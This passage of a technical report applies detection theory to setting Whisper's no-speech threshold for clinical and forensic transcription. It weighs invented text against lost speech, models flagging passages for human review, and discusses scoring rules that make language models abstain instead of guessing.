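This example applies the rule to Whisper-medium, using the false-alarm and miss rates that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published. The calculations from those rates are this report's own. They assume that each window either contains speech or doesn't, that all inventions are equally harmful, that all lost windows are equally harmful, and that the published rates apply to the new audio. "Projected" refers to the version with edited decoder activations.

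| Setting | Inventions, 50 windows silent | Speech windows lost, 950 with speech | Inventions, 500 windows silent | Speech windows lost, 500 with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.6 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 147.5 | 0.7 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 102.1 | 1.8 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 65.4 | 4.0 |
| Projected, threshold 0.6 | 2.5 | 66.8 | 25.5 | 35.2 |

With 50 silent windows (windows without speech), moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 removes about 8.2 inventions and loses about 6.3 more windows of speech. The change is worthwhile if an invention is more than 6.3/8.2, or about 0.76, times as harmful as a lost window. Moving from 0.4 to the projected system removes about 4 more inventions and loses about 59 more windows of speech, so it is worthwhile only if an invention is more than about 15 times as harmful as a lost window.

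If the two errors are equally serious, the best threshold in the table is 0.5, with 13.5 errors in total, compared with 14.1 at 0.4 and 16.1 at 0.6. The formula gives a consistent result. For a d' of 3.53, the best c is −0.83, which is between the values for thresholds of 0.5 (−0.94) and 0.4 (−0.64).

When half the windows are silent, both break-even ratios are 19 times lower. Moving from 0.6 to 0.4 is then worthwhile if an invention is more than 0.04 times as bad as a loss, and moving on to the projected system is worthwhile if it is more than 0.78 times as bad. A hospital that considers the two errors equally bad should therefore reject projection for the first set of recordings but prefer it to the other three settings for the second, even though the software is the same.

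The best setting can differ between patients. In the AphasiaBank interviews, 15 per cent of the audio was voiceless for the control group and 41 per cent for speakers with aphasia. With those shares, moving from 0.4 to projection would be worthwhile above a ratio of 4.4 for the controls and 1.1 for the speakers with aphasia.

In the mostly spoken recordings, if d' stayed at 3.53, a threshold stricter than 0.4 could remove those last 4 inventions while losing about 20 more windows instead of 59. The change would then be worthwhile if one invention did more than 5 times as much harm as one lost window.

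These ratios are approximate. The 0.76 depends on roughly 37 audiobook clips that Whisper rejected at 0.4 but not at 0.6, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 0.5 to 1.0. Audiobooks are also far clearer than most consultations. If quiet or unclear speech made the increase in misses ten times as large, the break-even ratio would rise to 7.6. A clinic should therefore repeat the calculation with rates from its own recordings.

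### The cost ratio in a medical note

In Asgari and colleagues' study of GPT-4's notes, 44 per cent of inventions were major, compared with 17 per cent of omissions, a ratio of about 2.6. Used as a rough estimate of how much worse an invention is than an omission, this ratio would favour a threshold of 0.4 for the mostly spoken recordings and projection for the half-silent ones. But the ratio is based on sentences in notes, and a lost window of audio might contain several symptoms or only a remark such as "let me just find the form".

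Inventions may also be harder for a reader to catch than other software faults. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that language models may carry greater risks than earlier medical software because their output is fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from an expert's. But when a model omits something, the reader has no sentence to question.

*For the record* warns that both kinds of error, omission and invention, can be serious enough to change how a patient is treated. A single mistake can involve both. In the simulated medication histories for *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, the scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", omitting a true statement and adding a false one. A blank field would have been safer, since it might have led the next clinician to ask about allergies.

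Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found missing words or content in the output of all six products it tested, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* says omissions were the most common error in other studies. But human notes have gaps too, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* calls omission particularly common in existing intensive-care records. How much harm a scribe's omissions do depends partly on whether the clinician would have recorded the missing detail.

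A hospital could use the method in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* to estimate the relative harm of inventions and omissions in its own notes. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Dividing the average rating for inventions by the average for omissions would give a first estimate of the ratio. The estimate would be rough, because a 4 may be far more than twice as bad as a 2 and physicians can rate only the omissions they notice.

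### The cost ratio in evidence

In a criminal case, both invented and missing words can make the accused look guilty. An invented sentence could be read as a confession, which seems to favour a very strict threshold, and Loakes sees some use in a nearly empty transcript. But leaving out a denial, a refusal or the start of a joke can make the remaining words look incriminating. If one of the men whose words Whisper left out of its transcript of the band rehearsal had been the accused, the jury would have read only the other side of the conversation.

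It is also unclear whose weighting of the errors should set the threshold. A prosecutor and a defendant would weigh the same missing sentence differently, and either may want to contest a threshold that a police force chose privately. Disclosing transcripts of the same recording made at two thresholds would show which passages depend on the choice.

The base rate of silence also varies widely. A police interview is mostly speech, while a hidden microphone may record an empty room for hours. If 90 per cent of windows were silent, moving from a threshold of 0.4 to projection would be worthwhile even if inventing text were only a tenth as harmful as losing speech. However, that result assumes audiobook miss rates, and the faint speech on a covert recording is the kind a strict system would lose. Changing the threshold can't solve this problem, because it comes from poor sensitivity.

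### Flagging for review

Software need not choose between printing doubtful text and deleting it. It can also flag the passage for a person to check, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest. Let q be the probability that nobody spoke in a window, and C_R the cost of a review. Printing costs q × C_FA on average, and leaving a blank costs (1 − q) × C_M. Flagging is the cheapest choice when

C_R / C_FA < q < 1 − C_R / C_M

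Suppose the penalty is 10 for printing invented text, 5 for leaving out real text and 1 for a review. If q is the probability that the text is invented, the software should print the text when q is below 0.1, leave a blank when q is above 0.8 and flag the text for review in between. Without the option of review, it should print the text when q is below one third and leave a blank when q is above that. If the penalty for a review were more than about 3.3, flagging would never be the best choice (author's example).

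Before using Whisper's no-speech probability as q, the tester has to check, on labelled recordings from the clinic, how often windows with a given score contain no speech. This check is needed because the base rate in the clinic may differ from the one in Whisper's training data.

In the example with 50 silent windows, Whisper-medium could print text with a no-speech probability up to 0.4, discard text above 0.6 and flag anything in between for a reviewer. It would flag 14 or 15 windows, eight of them inventions. At 30 seconds per window, the reviewer would listen to about seven minutes of the more than eight hours of audio. If the reviewer made no mistakes, the transcript would still contain 6.5 inventions but would lose only 1.3 windows of speech (author's calculation).

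Using projection to find more inventions would be much less efficient. If the projected system rejected everything that the unmodified model rejects at 0.4, it would add about 63 windows to the reviewer's list, and only four would be inventions. Landy notes that people set their criterion poorly when one kind of trial is much rarer than the other. A reviewer who hears real speech in 59 of those 63 windows may start approving them by habit.

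Reviewers also get tired. *Beyond detection rate* applies detection theory to the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's performance as they keep watching for something rare. A reviewer who catches fewer inventions late in a shift may have become worse at hearing whether a segment contains speech, or more willing to approve passages. The hospital could find out which by mixing in segments, some with speech and some without, whose contents it already knows. Reviewers' errors add to C_R and so narrow the range of passages worth flagging.

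Review works only if the audio still exists. Without it, a reviewer can judge only whether a sentence is plausible, and so would miss the plausible inventions that most need catching. A clinic that deletes recordings for privacy could keep the audio of flagged passages until someone has checked them. That would not help with inventions the software failed to flag, so the clinic should also keep a random sample of the remaining audio. In a court case, both sides need the complete original recording.

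### Scoring that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

Developers of language models also choose an operating point, often by training and selecting models for high benchmark scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes models more likely to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at someone's birthday therefore has an expected score of about 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Because a false alarm carries no penalty, β in the optimal rule is zero and the best criterion is to answer every time. Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

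They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. For 0.75 it is 3, although the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2. This is the same rule as for the recogniser, with the base rate already included in p. Some exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

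Word error rate has a similar flaw. It counts wrong and missing words equally, so when a recogniser is tested only on speech, leaving an unclear word blank doesn't improve its score. Penalising wrong words more than missing ones, and including audio without speech in the test, would remove the advantage of guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tested the proposal on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution lowered all four models' accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 71 to 61 per cent. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the same precaution raised all four models' scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

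The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections and adoption

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Their scoring also treats all wrong answers the same and doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

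Another difficulty is that the rule discourages an answer only when the model gives it too low a probability of being correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing and can be given with confidence. A model that has learned a common misconception may give it a high probability and answer, whatever the penalty.

Smaller models may also not adjust to the stated threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models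 abstain slightly less. The wording of the prompt therefore shifted their criterion far more than the stated penalty for errors did.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. Software prompted the model to estimate the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the adjusted estimate was below the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 to 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. But when Moon derived the adjustment from one set of trivia questions and applied it to a harder set, the system scored worse at 0.75 than if it had never answered. A hospital that sets its threshold using recordings from elsewhere runs the same risk.

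Training has had mixed results. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when the rule requires it to answer more. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1 per cent to more than 93 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes another training method, after an earlier one failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

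By late 2026, researchers were using stated thresholds in experiments and in training, but none of these papers reports that a major leaderboard has adopted such thresholds. Some evaluations penalise errors, for example with a "net score" that Kalai and colleagues describe, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This amounts to a threshold of 0.5 for every question, whether it concerns an acronym or the load limit of a lift.

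### A checklist for reporting

Invention rates depend on what each study counts, so a rate is hard to use without the details below. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, also notes this dependence. The right-hand column gives the details for Whisper-medium at a threshold of 0.4. The intervals, d', c and the cost ratio are the author's calculations, and the intervals treat all clips as independent.

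| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Trial types and numbers | 18,153 clips of environmental sound and 5,559 of audiobooks; no room tone, noisy speech or consultations |
| What counts as a response | Any text left after the no-speech filter |
| Threshold and software | No-speech probability of 0.4 in OpenAI's own version of Whisper |
| False-alarm rate, with interval | 13.1% (about 12.2 to 13.9), averaged over three collections |
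| Miss rate, with interval | 0.8% (about 0.6 to 1.1) |
| Sensitivity and criterion | d' = 3.53, c = −0.64 |
| Accuracy of the words | Word error rate of 5.8% |
| Base rate in actual use | Unknown; 95% speech in the first example above |
| Cost ratio that justifies the threshold | An invention costs at least 1.2 times as much as a loss, for 0.4 to beat 0.5 at that base rate |
| Review | Share of passages flagged, reviewers' own hit and false-alarm rates, and how long the audio is kept; the study included no reviewers |
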